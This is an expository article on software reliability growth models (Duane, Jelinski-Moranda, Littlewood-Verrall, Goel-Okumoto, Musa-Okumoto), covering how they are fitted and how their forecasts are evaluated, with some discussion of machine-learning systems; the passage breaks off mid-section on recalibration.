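# Software reliability growth models and deployed machine-learning systems

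## What is reliability growth?

Reliability growth is a fall in a system's failure rate that results from people finding and fixing its faults. Aircraft engineers were modelling it by the 1950s, and researchers began applying the idea to computer programs in the early 1970s (Lyu, 2002, *Software Reliability Theory*). They developed software reliability growth models, which are statistical models that fit a falling failure rate to a program's past failures and extrapolate it. The standard definition of software reliability, which Lyu repeats, is the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. A reliability figure therefore means little until someone has settled what counts as a failure, how to measure the period and which environment is meant.

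### Faults, failures and inputs

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what it was required to do. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, divide a program's operation into runs, each of which turns inputs into outputs, and count a failure whenever the outputs depart from the requirements. A correct answer that arrives too late is also a failure. A fault is a defect in the system that causes failures when certain inputs or conditions arise. It stays in the code until a programmer removes it.

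A hypothetical car park's pay machine calculates the length of a stay by subtracting the entry time from the exit time, ignoring the date. A driver who arrives at 9:00 and leaves at 11:00 correctly pays for two hours. For a driver who arrives at 22:00 and leaves at 1:00, the program calculates a stay of minus 21 hours, and the barrier does not open. The fault was there from the first day, and every paying driver ran the faulty line, but only a stay across midnight caused a failure. Season-ticket holders never ran the line because their cards open the barrier directly. Lyu uses the term "fail set" for the inputs that make a fault cause a failure. Here, the fail set consists of all paid stays that cross midnight.

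How often the fault does harm depends on the size of its fail set and on how often users supply inputs from that set. The machine could run for years without failing in an office car park that closes at 20:00, but beside a concert hall it would fail every night there was a show. Engineers call the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in actual use its operational profile. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study of US defence systems, warns that the same software is very likely to have different reliability under different profiles. Ordinary software is deterministic, as the study also points out. It produces the same result every time it gets the same inputs, so the element of chance is in which input comes next.

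Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of use at a given moment. If 3 in every 1,000 exits follow a stay across midnight, the date fault contributes 3 failures per 1,000 exits. If faults act independently of one another, a program's total failure intensity is the sum of their contributions. Lyu defends that assumption with a 1979 study of 15 projects, which found no significant correlation between failures.

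### The find-and-fix cycle

Reliability growth requires a repeated cycle of finding and correcting failures. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) lists four elements: discovering a way the system fails; reporting it to the designers; tracing the root cause and proposing a correction; and approving and implementing the correction. Testing then resumes on the changed system, partly to check that the correction worked. The handbook also distinguishes a repair, which restores the system to its former state, from a fix, which changes the design. Only a fix can produce growth. Restarting the pay machine after it has rejected a driver is a repair, so the next driver who stays past midnight will be stuck too.

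Suppose that a program goes through this cycle for 300 hours of use and leaves the following record.

| Hours of use | Failures | Cumulative failures | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 to 200 | 5 | 15 | 0.05 |
| 200 to 300 | 2 | 17 | 0.02 |

The cumulative number of failures can never go down, so reliability growth appears as a flattening curve, which rises by 10, then 5, then 2. The slope of this curve is the failure intensity, which falls to a fifth of its starting value. Modellers use a smoothed version of the curve, called the mean value function, which gives the expected number of failures up to any given amount of use.

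The gains shrink as the work goes on because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first. Suppose one fault causes a failure every 20 hours on average and another every 1,000 hours. After 100 hours of use, the chance that a fault has not yet caused a failure is below 1% for the frequent fault and about 90% for the rare one. Testers will therefore almost certainly find the frequent fault first, and fixing it lowers the failure intensity fifty times as much as fixing the rare one would. *Reliability growth models*, a teaching note by Ian Sommerville of the University of St Andrews, gives this explanation and adds that programmers sometimes introduce a new fault when they change a program. If the new fault causes failures more often than the old one did, the new release is less reliable than the last.

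Real failure records are less regular than the table. Lyu gives a sample of 24 failures over 72 hours, with counts of 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 in successive eight-hour periods. The counts clearly fall over the full 72 hours, but the first 32 hours show no improvement.

### Separating a trend from luck

Because failures arrive irregularly even when nothing about the program changes, the models need a description of chance. Nearly all of them start from the Poisson process, the usual model for events such as telephone calls reaching a switchboard. It assumes that the counts in separate stretches of use are independent, that the chance of a failure in a very short stretch is proportional to the length of the stretch, and that two failures never coincide. If the intensity is a constant λ, the probability of exactly k failures in an amount of use t is

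P(k failures) = (λt)^k · e^(−λt) / k!

and the expected number is λt. A program with an intensity of 0.02 failures per hour should have 2 failures in 100 hours, on average. It will have none in about 14% of such stretches, and five or more in about 5%.

For a program under repair the constant has to go. The engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, replaces the fixed λ with a function of time and leaves the rest of the reasoning as it was. This is the non-homogeneous Poisson process, a model of random events whose expected rate changes over time. The expected number of failures up to t is now the area under the intensity curve,

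m(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du

and m(t) takes the place of λt in the earlier formula. If the intensity falls in a straight line from 0.12 to 0.02 failures per hour over 200 hours, for instance, the area is 14, so the model's expected count is 14 failures. The growth models differ mainly in the shape that they give to this curve.

We can use the formulas to check whether the record of 10, 5 and 2 failures could be luck. If the program never changed and failed at the record's average rate of 17 failures per 300 hours, it would have 10 or more failures in the first hundred hours about 6% of the time, and 2 or fewer in the last hundred about 8% of the time. Neither result is very surprising alone, but the chance of both is roughly 1 in 200. The record is therefore fair evidence that the intensity fell. It is much weaker evidence that the fixes were responsible, since the same counts would appear if the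 users had moved on to easier work.

### Why exposure means use

Reliability growth is plotted against exposure, the amount of use over which someone counts failures. Lyu reports that every software reliability model measured exposure in calendar time until 1975. John Musa of Bell Laboratories then argued for execution time, the time the processor spends running the program. Musa and Ackerman give the reason: "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." Later comparisons favoured execution time.

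Counting failures per calendar week can overstate or understate reliability growth, because the count depends on how much the software is used. Suppose an office program fails once in every 50 hours of use. In June, staff run it for 500 hours a week and see about 10 failures a week. In August, when most of them are on holiday, they run it for 100 hours a week and see about 2. Weekly failures have fallen by 80%, although the program hasn't changed. If a product's sales are doubling, its weekly failures can rise even as each copy becomes more reliable.

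Besides processor time, Musa, in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, allows "natural" units such as transactions, telephone calls, queries and API calls (requests that one program sends to another). For machine-learning systems, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting calls to the algorithm, or miles driven for a self-driving car.

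Even a good unit of exposure can mislead, because an hour of testing may strain software much more than an hour of ordinary use. Musa and Ackerman describe a Hewlett-Packard study of the built-in software of a new computer terminal. Testing ended at an estimated 0.294 failures per test hour. Customers ran such terminals for about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the engineers converted the estimate to 0.067 failures per calendar hour. The rate they found in customer use was lower by a factor of 47,805. The test engineers had worked the terminals far harder than customers would and had tried to make them fail. Part of the gap may also come from the counting, because the engineers inferred field failures from the dates on which customers' units received revised software, which would have missed any failure that didn't lead to a revision.

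### What the models are for

Nobody can test every input, so a team has to decide when it has tested enough, and growth models were developed to help with that decision. Musa and Ackerman work through a system test with 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time, spread over 73 calendar days. Their program used the pattern of those failures to estimate that the failure intensity in service would be about 0.85 per processor hour, and below 1.47 with 95% confidence. To reach the release target, the team would most likely need about 5 more hours of processor time and would meet 5 more failures. The cautious estimates were 10.2 hours and 14 failures. A manager can use such estimates to set a date and a budget, or to see that the target is out of reach and renegotiate it.

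The estimate of 0.85 failures per processor hour is about a tenth of the plain average over the whole test, which is 8.9. Musa and Ackerman halve the rates seen in testing because the testers avoided repeating similar cases, and this lowers the average to about 4.4. The remaining drop, a factor of five, comes from the model, which assumes that the fixes worked and that the downward trend in the record is real.

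Others have used reliability growth models for similar purposes. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, applied them to several releases at Tandem Computers to judge whether the software was ready to ship and how many failures customers might encounter afterwards. According to the National Academies, planners in US weapons development use the models to design test programmes, assess current reliability and check whether a system is on course to meet its requirement.

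### Growth and the measurement of a fixed system

Reliability engineers use "growth" to mean improvement that comes from changing the system, although people sometimes use the word for any improvement in a failure record. The Department of Defense defines it as improvement due to corrective action, and a defence manual from SaRS, the UK's Safety and Reliability Society, reserves the word for deliberate improvement through methodical changes. A system that nobody changes cannot grow in this sense, though its failure rate is still worth knowing.

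Estimating a program's failure rate is simpler when the code doesn't change. Musa and Ackerman describe a buyer who wants to check a supplier's claim of 0.1 failures per processor hour. The buyer runs the program on inputs drawn from the agreed operational profile and sees failures at 8, 16 and 62 hours. After two failures it is too early to decide. The third comes late enough for the buyer to accept the claim, under a test designed with a 10% risk of wrongly accepting it and a 10% risk of wrongly rejecting it. Because the code stayed the same, every hour of the test is evidence about the program the buyer will receive. When programmers fix faults during testing, the early hours are evidence about an older version of the program. A growth model lets the analyst use those hours anyway, but the analyst has to assume a pattern for the improvement.

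It also assumes that the conditions of use stay the same. The National Academies give the example of a system that engineers test at low temperatures, fix, and then test at high temperatures. Its measured reliability may drop even though it now has fewer ways to fail. In software, a shift in the operational profile can likewise lower measured reliability, or raise it without any fix.

### Learned models

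In a machine-learning system, training produces the rule that turns inputs into outputs, instead of a programmer writing it. An algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples or score well on some measure. Developers can change the result later by retraining, which repeats the training, usually on new or additional data, or by fine-tuning, which adjusts the existing weights using a smaller, more specific set of examples. They can also leave the weights alone and change other parts of the system, such as the prompt (standing instructions sent with each user's request) or the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. Each of these changes creates a new version, if a version is defined as one fixed configuration of weights, prompts, filters and tools.

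Hong and colleagues apply the Poisson models to machine-learning systems, with two reservations. A learned model's performance depends more heavily on its operating environment than an ordinary program's does, and the model may contain errors that nobody can remove, in which case its reliability need not approach 1 however long it is tested. The pay machine's programmer can correct the error for every stay across midnight by changing one line. It is much less clear that another round of training can fix a whole class of failures in this way. Developers still retrain and patch their models often, and expect them to fail less afterwards. Do these changes produce reliability growth, and could records from actual use show it?

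## How do the main models turn past failures into a forecast?

Every growth model starts from an assumption about how failure intensity falls as people find and fix faults. This assumption determines the general shape of the curve of cumulative failures, and the model's parameters determine its exact form. An analyst chooses the parameter values that best fit the failures so far, then extends the curve to later hours of use. The models differ in what they assume about faults and repairs, and these differences matter most in the extended part of the curve.

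### Duane's learning curve and Crow's power law

The oldest of the models still in common use came from hardware. J. T. Duane published a study of development tests on aircraft accessories in 1964. When he plotted cumulative failures against cumulative test time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line, as the National Research Council recounts. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, so the expected number of failures by time T is

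m(T) = μT^β

The parameter μ sets the scale, and β is the slope of Duane's line. If β is 1, failures accumulate at a steady rate. The system is improving if β is below 1 and getting worse if it is above 1. With β = 0.5, a team has to test four times as long to see twice as many failures, so a system with 10 failures in its first 100 hours should have 20 by hour 400 and 40 by hour 1,600.

Duane had found a regularity in his plots, without a theory of chance to go with it. In the 1970s L. H. Crow supplied one by treating the failures as a non-homogeneous Poisson process with intensity

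λ(T) = μβT^(β−1)

The current failure intensity is β times the average failure rate so far. A system with 10 failures in 100 hours has averaged 0.10 failures per hour, so if β is 0.5, its current intensity is 0.05 per hour. Crow's version became the standard in US defence testing.

The National Research Council points out two weaknesses in the power law. For an improving system, the formula gives an infinite failure intensity at the start of testing. It also makes the intensity fall smoothly throughout a test, even while nobody is changing the design, whereas real improvement comes in steps as engineers install fixes. The power law doesn't represent individual faults or repairs, which the first software models tried to include.

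### Jelinski and Moranda: equal faults and perfect repairs

Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*, started from the faults themselves. They worked at McDonnell Douglas Astronautics and developed their model for US Navy software and for parts of the Apollo programme, according to Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*. The model assumes that a program begins with N faults and that each of them adds the same amount, φ, to the failure intensity. After every failure, the programmers remove the responsible fault at once and introduce no new one. By the time the program is waiting for its i-th failure, i − 1 faults have gone, so the intensity is

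λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

Suppose a program has 20 faults and φ is 0.005 per hour. Its failure intensity starts at 0.10 per hour, and each repair lowers it by 0.005. The average wait is 10 hours for the first failure, 20 hours between the tenth and eleventh, and 200 hours between the nineteenth and twentieth. Adding up these waits gives the expected time to remove any number of faults. Removing the last three, for example, should take about 67 + 100 + 200 = 367 hours.

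Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, accept the model's treatment of randomness but find it implausible that every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Even when a repair certainly works, nobody can be sure whether the fault it removed caused many failures or few. The reductions are also unlikely to be equal on average, because the faults that cause the most failures usually turn up first. A model that assumes equal reductions will therefore overestimate reliability at the end of testing.

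Perfect repair is a strong assumption too. John Musa's execution-time model, which he built on Jelinski and Moranda's, includes a factor for the number of faults programmers remove per failure, minus any new ones they introduce. Farr reports that this factor lay between 0.94 and 1.00 in the projects Musa examined, so the assumption was close to correct for those projects.

### Littlewood and Verrall: repairs that may fail

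A programmer who changes a line of code usually hopes to have improved the program but doesn't know by how much. Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, included that uncertainty in their model. They used only the lengths of the working periods between failures, not the program's internal structure.

In the Littlewood-Verrall model, the program has a definite failure rate λᵢ between failures i − 1 and i. The analyst does not know this rate and describes it with a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities. The distribution has a shape parameter α and a second parameter ψ(i) that increases with i, and its mean is α/ψ(i). A common choice is ψ(i) = β₀ + β₁i, where β₁ reflects how much the repairs tend to help. The mean rate therefore falls with every repair, although the actual rate may not. *Bayesian Inference for Littlewood-Verrall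 Reliability Model* states the exact condition, which is that for any given value, the probability that the program's failure rate is at or below it never decreases from one repair to the next.

If α = 2 and a repair raises ψ from 100 to 200 hours, the average rate halves, from 0.02 to 0.01 failures per hour. But the distributions of the rate before and after the repair overlap so much that there is still a 26% chance that the repair made the program less reliable.

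Averaging over the unknown rate also changes how the forecast behaves between failures. After t hours without a failure, the estimated rate is

α / (t + ψ(i))

as *Bayesian Inference for Littlewood-Verrall Reliability Model* derives. In the example, the estimate starts at 0.01 per hour after the repair and drops to 0.005 if the program then runs for 200 hours without failing. Nobody has touched the code in those hours. The estimate falls because a long quiet stretch is evidence that the repair was a good one.

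### Goel and Okumoto: a finite supply of failures

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, returned to the Poisson framework and worked out a suitable mean value function for software. Their model is probably the easiest to derive. Let a be the number of faults that testers would be expected to find if they never stopped, and let m(t) be the expected number found by time t, so that a − m(t) are left. Assume that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number left:

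dm/dt = b(a − m), with m(0) = 0

The number left, a − m, shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, just as a radioactive substance decays. It must therefore equal ae^(−bt), which gives

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

and a failure intensity of

λ(t) = abe^(−bt)

The parameter b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. With a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour, the failure intensity starts at 1 per hour and halves every 69 hours as long as testing and fixing continue.

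Jelinski and Moranda's assumptions lead to the same average curve as Goel and Okumoto's. If each of N faults appears at rate φ, the chance that a given fault has appeared by time t is 1 − e^(−φt), and the expected number found is N times that. Jelinski and Moranda assume the program contains exactly N faults, while Goel and Okumoto let the total vary around an average of a, which need not be a whole number.

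### Musa and Okumoto: gains that shrink

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, replaced the equal steps with shrinking ones. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, sets out the assumption: the intensity falls exponentially with the expected number of failures so far,

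λ = λ₀e^(−θm)

where λ₀ is the intensity at the start. Each failure and its repair now lower the intensity by the same percentage instead of the same amount. If θ is 0.0135, the percentage is about 1.3. A repair made at 1 failure per hour takes off about 0.013 per hour, and a repair made at 0.1 takes off only a tenth as much. This fits the idea that testers find the most troublesome faults first.

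To get the curve, note that the intensity is the slope of m, so dm/dt = λ₀e^(−θm). Moving the terms in m to one side gives

e^(θm) dm = λ₀ dt

and integrating from the start of testing gives (e^(θm) − 1)/θ = λ₀t. Solving for m,

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

and the intensity at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt)

A logarithm grows without limit, though more and more slowly, so this model sets no limit on the total number of failures. In *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) class it with Duane's model as "infinite" and attribute the lack of a limit to the new faults that repairs introduce. A very large number of rare faults would have much the same effect. The failure intensity also takes longer to halve each time, whereas under the Goel-Okumoto model every halving takes equally long. With λ₀ = 1 and θ = 0.0135, the first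 halving takes 74 hours, the second 148 and the third 296.

### S-shaped curves

In all the models so far, an improving program fails most often at the beginning. In some records, though, failures come slowly at first, perhaps because the testers are still learning the system or because much of it is not yet ready to run. The curve of cumulative failures then bends upwards before it flattens, forming an S shape.

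One common version changes the Goel-Okumoto formula to

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

In the delayed S-shaped model, the failure intensity starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/b and then falls back toward zero. The same formula results if each fault passes through two random stages, each at rate b, before testers count it, for example a first failure and then a successful diagnosis. With b = 0.02 per hour, the peak comes at hour 50, when testers have found about 26% of the eventual total.

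The Gompertz curve, which biologists also use to describe the growth of microbes, has three parameters:

m(t) = ak^(b^t), with k and b between 0 and 1

Here a is again the eventual total, k is the share of that total already included at the start, and b sets how slowly the curve levels off. If k is small enough for the curve to have an S shape, it is steepest at about 37% of the total. The curve describes a shape more than it explains debugging. With a = 100 and k = 0.02, for example, it starts at 2 failures before anyone has used the program.

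An S-shaped model needs failure data from after the curve's inflection point, where the cumulative failure count stops accelerating. Data from before that point contain almost no information about where the count will level off.

### What the models take for granted

Mičko and colleagues list assumptions of the traditional models that modern projects often violate. The models assume that programmers repair each fault as soon as it appears and add no new code during testing. They also assume that the tests match the operational profile and that an hour of testing in March is equivalent to an hour in June. Open-source projects in particular add features all the time, and anyone can report a bug, including one that has already been reported.

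The effect of violating a given assumption is hard to judge. New features tend to straighten the curve of cumulative failures because they bring new faults, while rerunning old tests tends to flatten it because they rarely find anything. A project that does both could produce a smooth curve for reasons that have little to do with reliability.

Farr describes how Jelinski and Moranda later extended their model to unfinished programs by multiplying the failure intensity by the fraction of the program that exists so far. When half the code is written, the model predicts half the failure intensity that the finished program would have with the same number of faults. The analyst therefore has to know how large the finished program will be, and Farr doubts that any manager knows this. All the models above predict that an improving program's failure intensity would fall to zero if testing and fixing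 went on forever, so none of them allows for a steady rate of failures that repairs cannot remove.

### Testing for a trend

Before fitting any of these curves, an analyst should check that the record shows improvement at all. Mičko and colleagues recommend a statistical test for the purpose, such as Laplace's. If the intensity is constant, failures are as likely to come in one part of the test as in another, so their average time should be close to the midpoint. If the program is improving, more of them come early and the average falls below the midpoint. For n failures at times t₁ to tₙ during a test of length T, with average t̄, the Laplace statistic is

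u = (t̄ − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

The denominator is the typical distance between the average and the midpoint when only chance separates them. In that case, with more than a handful of failures, u closely follows the standard normal distribution, and a value below −1.64 occurs about 5% of the time. A large positive value suggests that the program is getting worse.

When the record has only counts for k equal periods, the analyst can number the periods from 0 to k − 1 and compare the average number with its midpoint:

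u = (Σ i·nᵢ − n(k − 1)/2) / √(n(k² − 1)/12)

where nᵢ is the count in period i. The hypothetical program with 10, 5 and 2 failures in successive hundred-hour periods gives

u = (9 − 17)/3.37 = −2.4

A program with a constant intensity would produce a value this low a little under 1% of the time.

In Lyu's sample of 24 failures, the test result depends on when an analyst runs it. Over the full 72 hours, u is −2.2, which is good evidence of a falling failure rate. Over the first 32 hours, u is +0.2, so an analyst who ran the test then would have had no reason to fit a growth model.

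### Fitting the parameters

The usual way to choose parameter values is maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the observed record most probable. If the analyst knows the time of every failure, the logarithm of that probability (strictly, a probability density) for a Poisson model is

ln L = Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − m(T)

The first term is larger when the curve has a high intensity at the moments when failures happened. The second lowers the total for curves that predict too many failures overall. For the Goel-Okumoto model, setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

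a = n / (1 − e^(−bT))

1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1) = t̄

A computer solves the second equation for b, and the first then gives a. For any positive b, the left-hand side of the second equation is less than T/2, so a solution exists only if the average failure time is in the first half of the test, which is also when the Laplace statistic is negative. The same condition applies to failure counts in equal periods. The first 32 hours of Lyu's sample do not meet it, so the Goel-Okumoto model has no usable fit for them.

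Many records contain only totals for each day or month. Nafreen and Fiondella, in *Software Reliability Models with Bathtub-shaped Fault Detection*, give the likelihood for such grouped counts, which in general form is

ln L = Σ [kᵢ ln(m(tᵢ) − m(tᵢ₋₁)) − ln kᵢ!] − m(tₙ)

where kᵢ is the number of failures in the period ending at tᵢ, and tₙ is the end of the last period. For the record of 10, 5 and 2 failures, the best Goel-Okumoto values are a = 18.8 and b = 0.0077 per hour. The fitted curve has expected counts of 10.2, 4.7 and 2.2, which is very close to what happened. It puts the intensity at hour 300 at 0.014 failures per hour and implies that about two faults remain.

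The estimate of two remaining faults is much less certain than the close match makes it look. A curve with a total of 45 faults and a correspondingly smaller b also lies within the usual 95% limits for this record, and it would mean that 28 faults remain in the program. Three counts are enough to locate the curve within the range of the data, but they do little to narrow down the height at which it will level off.

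Littlewood and Sofer found the same problem when they fitted the Jelinski-Moranda model to real failure data collected by Musa. In one system, the best estimate of N was infinite for the first 150 failures, because the intervals between failures were not getting longer. In another, from the 25th failure onwards, the best estimate of N was exactly the number of faults already found. After each repair, the fitted model therefore implied that no faults remained, but the program failed again each time. Littlewood and Sofer explain the instability with a plot of intensity against the number of repairs. The data lie at the left of the plot, so they determine the starting intensity fairly well. N is the point far to the right where the line reaches zero, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in N.

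To correct this, they averaged over many possible values of the starting intensity and the improvement per repair, weighting each combination by how well it explained the failure record, instead of relying on the single best pair. This gave better predictions on every one of Musa's data sets that they tried, although they still assumed that each repair lowered the intensity by the same amount.

The search for the best parameter values can also fail for purely numerical reasons. Farr reports routines that never converged or that gave different answers from different starting points. Nafreen and Fiondella avoid much of this by adjusting one parameter at a time, so that each step can only improve the fit.

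Some analysts instead use least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the cumulative counts. Merkel did so for self-driving cars because the companies had published monthly mileage rather than the distance at each event. Least squares is easy to run, but each cumulative count includes all the earlier ones, so a chance excess in one month raises every later point. Treating those points as independent makes the fit look more certain than it is. The likelihood for grouped counts avoids this problem because it uses each period's failures only once.

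### Equally good fits with different forecasts

The Musa-Okumoto and power-law models also fit the record of 10, 5 and 2 failures well. The best Musa-Okumoto curve has expected counts of 10.1, 4.2 and 2.7, and the best power law has 10.2, 3.9 and 2.9. The record is only about a third more probable under the best of the three models than under the worst, so it gives almost no reason to choose one over another. Yet for the next 300 hours, the Goel-Okumoto model forecasts 1.7 failures, the Musa-Okumoto model 4.8 and the power law 6.5.

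A longer failure record does not necessarily help. For example, a Goel-Okumoto model with a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour and a Musa-Okumoto model with λ₀ = 1 per hour and θ = 0.0135 both start at 1 failure per hour and predict about 63 failures by hour 100.

| Hours of use | Expected failures, Goel-Okumoto | Expected failures, Musa-Okumoto | Failures per hour, Goel-Okumoto | Failures per hour, Musa-Okumoto |
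|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 38 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 300 | 95 | 120 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 198 | 0.00005 | 0.07 |

During the first 100 hours, the two curves never differ by more than 1.2 failures. Chance alone would typically move a count of 63 by about 8 in either direction, so an analyst could not tell from the cumulative count which model was right. At hour 300, the predicted failure rates differ by a factor of four. By hour 1,000, the Goel-Okumoto model predicts about one failure in 22,000 hours, and the Musa-Okumoto model predicts about one in 14.5 hours.

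The two forecasts differ because the models make different assumptions about rare faults. The Goel-Okumoto model assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, so testers soon run out of them. The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that the supply of faults is unlimited and that the remaining ones get harder and harder to find. Most failures in the first 100 hours come from frequent faults, so they provide little evidence about the rare ones.

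Another 200 hours of testing would usually show which model is more accurate, since the first predicts 32 more failures between hours 100 and 300 and the second predicts 57. But a manager who wants a forecast at hour 100 needs it to decide whether to do that testing.

Measures of fit cannot replace the missing evidence. Mičko and colleagues fitted nine models to the bug reports of 88 open-source projects and calculated R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The average was 0.935 for the Goel-Okumoto model and 0.931 for the Musa-Okumoto model. Cumulative counts never fall, so almost any smooth rising curve will follow them well. A confidence interval calculated from one model covers uncertainty about that model's parameters but leaves out the possibility that another model is right. A cautious analyst would fit several models and report how much their forecasts differ. Comparing each model's earlier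 forecasts with the failures that followed is a better guide than the fit.

### How much more testing?

After fitting a model, the analyst can rearrange its formula for λ(t) to find how much more testing is needed to reach a target intensity. For a present intensity λ₁ and a target λ₂, the two models give the following:

| | Further hours of use | Further failures |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | (1/b) ln(λ₁/λ₂) | (λ₁ − λ₂)/b |
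| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ)(1/λ₂ − 1/λ₁) | (1/θ) ln(λ₁/λ₂) |

Suppose the example program's manager asks at hour 100 how long it will take to get down to 0.05 failures per hour. The Goel-Okumoto model estimates the present intensity at 0.37 failures per hour and predicts that the team will need about 200 more hours, during which it will see 32 more failures. The Musa-Okumoto model estimates the intensity at 0.43 and predicts about 1,307 more hours and 159 more failures. If the manager schedules 200 hours and the second model is right, the program will still be failing at four times the target rate after those hours.

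The number of failures affects the plan because someone has to diagnose and repair each one. If that takes a programmer five hours on average, the first forecast means 160 hours of repair work and the second nearly 800. Musa's execution-time model turns such figures into calendar dates. As Farr explains it, the pace of testing at any moment depends on whichever resource is scarcest. Early on, failures come faster than programmers can correct them. Later, the limiting resource is the testers who identify failures, and towards the end, when failures are far apart, it is computer time. The analyst works out how long each phase will last and adds up the durations.

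The two plans differ even more when the target is tighter. Reaching 0.01 failures per hour would take about 360 more hours from hour 100 under the Goel-Okumoto model, and more than 7,200 under the Musa-Okumoto model. The first might take a few weeks on a handful of machines, while the second could make the target too expensive. Since the data at hour 100 give no reason to prefer either model, the manager might do better to commit to a shorter period of testing and then refit both.

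All these figures assume that the team keeps fixing the faults it finds. According to *E-Notes on Software Reliability Engineering*, the failure rate should stay constant after release unless debugging continues. A forecast for an unchanged released program should therefore use the failure intensity at the end of testing, provided that customers use the program as the testers did. If the team stops fixing faults at 0.05 failures per hour, the program has a 61% chance of running for any ten hours of use without a failure, even if the fitted curve continues to fall.

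## How well have the models predicted failures in ordinary software?

Growth models have forecast failures well for some programs and badly for others, and researchers have found no model that is the most accurate on every set of failure data. Much of the published evidence is of little use for judging forecasts, because it shows only how closely a curve fits the failures used to draw it.

### Forecasting one failure at a time

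In a fair test, the analyst forecasts each failure without using data from that failure. The usual procedure is one-step-ahead prediction. The analyst fits a model to, say, the first 20 failures, forecasts the wait for the 21st, and compares the forecast with the actual wait. The analyst then adds the 21st failure to the data and refits the model to forecast the 22nd. A record of 100 failures yields 80 forecasts.

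The procedure also works for counts. The hypothetical program failed 10, 5 and then 2 times in successive hundred-hour periods. At hour 200, an analyst would have had only the first two counts, which the Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto and power-law models can all match exactly. For the next hundred hours, the three models forecast 2.5, 3.4 and 4.0 failures respectively. The Goel-Okumoto forecast was closest to the actual count of 2, but a single count this small could easily have favoured another model.

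In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) developed ways to score a whole series of such forecasts, so that users could choose a model for each program instead of looking for one that is best in general. Abdel-Ghaly's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* (1986), explains why they scored the forecasts and not the models' assumptions. A forecast depends on the model, the method of estimating its parameters and the way the analyst turns the estimates into a prediction. A mistake in any of these can ruin the forecast, and even the simplest models are too complicated for the usual tests of fit.

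### Finding bias with the u-plot

A growth model's forecast of the next failure is a probability distribution, so the analyst cannot just subtract the forecast from the outcome. The u-plot gets round this by asking how much probability the forecast had given to a failure arriving as early as the real one did:

u = F(t)

Here t is the actual wait and F(t) is the forecast probability of a wait no longer than t. If a model forecasts exponentially distributed waits averaging 20 hours, and the program fails after 10 hours, then u = 1 − e^(−10/20) = 0.39.

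If the forecasts are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and about half below 0.5. The u-plot shows the proportion of values at or below each x from 0 to 1, and for good forecasts it stays close to the diagonal. When failures keep arriving sooner than forecast, small values pile up and the plot rises above the diagonal, which means the forecasts are too optimistic. If the plot is below the diagonal, they are too pessimistic.

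For example, suppose a model always forecasts an average wait twice as long as the true one. With exponential waits, the proportion of values at or below x is then

G(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²

so 75% of the values fall below 0.5, and the widest gap between the plot and the diagonal is 0.25. A gap of that size becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level only after about 30 forecasts, even though the model is wrong by a factor of two. Smaller biases need much longer records. Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, raised the shortage of data as his main objection to the method. The u-plot needs larger data sets to validate it, as Jones argued in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), an exchange on a mailing list about system safety.

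A model can also have a good u-plot because its errors cancel, as when its predictions are too optimistic early in the record and too pessimistic later. Abdel-Ghaly therefore adds a second plot, the y-plot, which keeps the values of u in time order and so shows any trend in the errors.

### Comparing two models

A model's prequential likelihood is the product of the probabilities (for exact times, the probability densities) that its forecasts gave to the actual outcomes. Dividing one model's prequential likelihood by another's gives the prequential likelihood ratio. If the ratio keeps rising as failures accumulate, the first model is forecasting better.

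In the hypothetical record, the outcome of two failures had a forecast probability at hour 200 of 0.26 under the Goel-Okumoto model, 0.20 under the Musa-Okumoto model and 0.15 under the power law. The ratio of the first to the last is about 1.8, which is weak evidence for Goel-Okumoto over the power law, but the ratios from successive forecasts multiply. If the true average wait between failures is 10 hours, and one model forecasts it correctly while another forecasts 20, each failure will typically multiply the ratio by about 1.2, so it will reach roughly 48 after 20 failures.

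The ratio penalises both biased forecasts and forecasts that fluctuate without reason. But it cannot show that a model is good, because the better of two models may still be poor. Abdel-Ghaly recommends using the ratio to choose between models and the u-plot to check whether the chosen model is biased.

### Recalibration

Someone who knows that a clock runs ten minutes slow can still use it to tell the time. Recalibration treats a biased growth model in the same way. The analyst draws the u-plot of the model's past forecasts, smooths it into a curve G, and replaces the next forecast F(t) with

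F*(t) = G(F(t))

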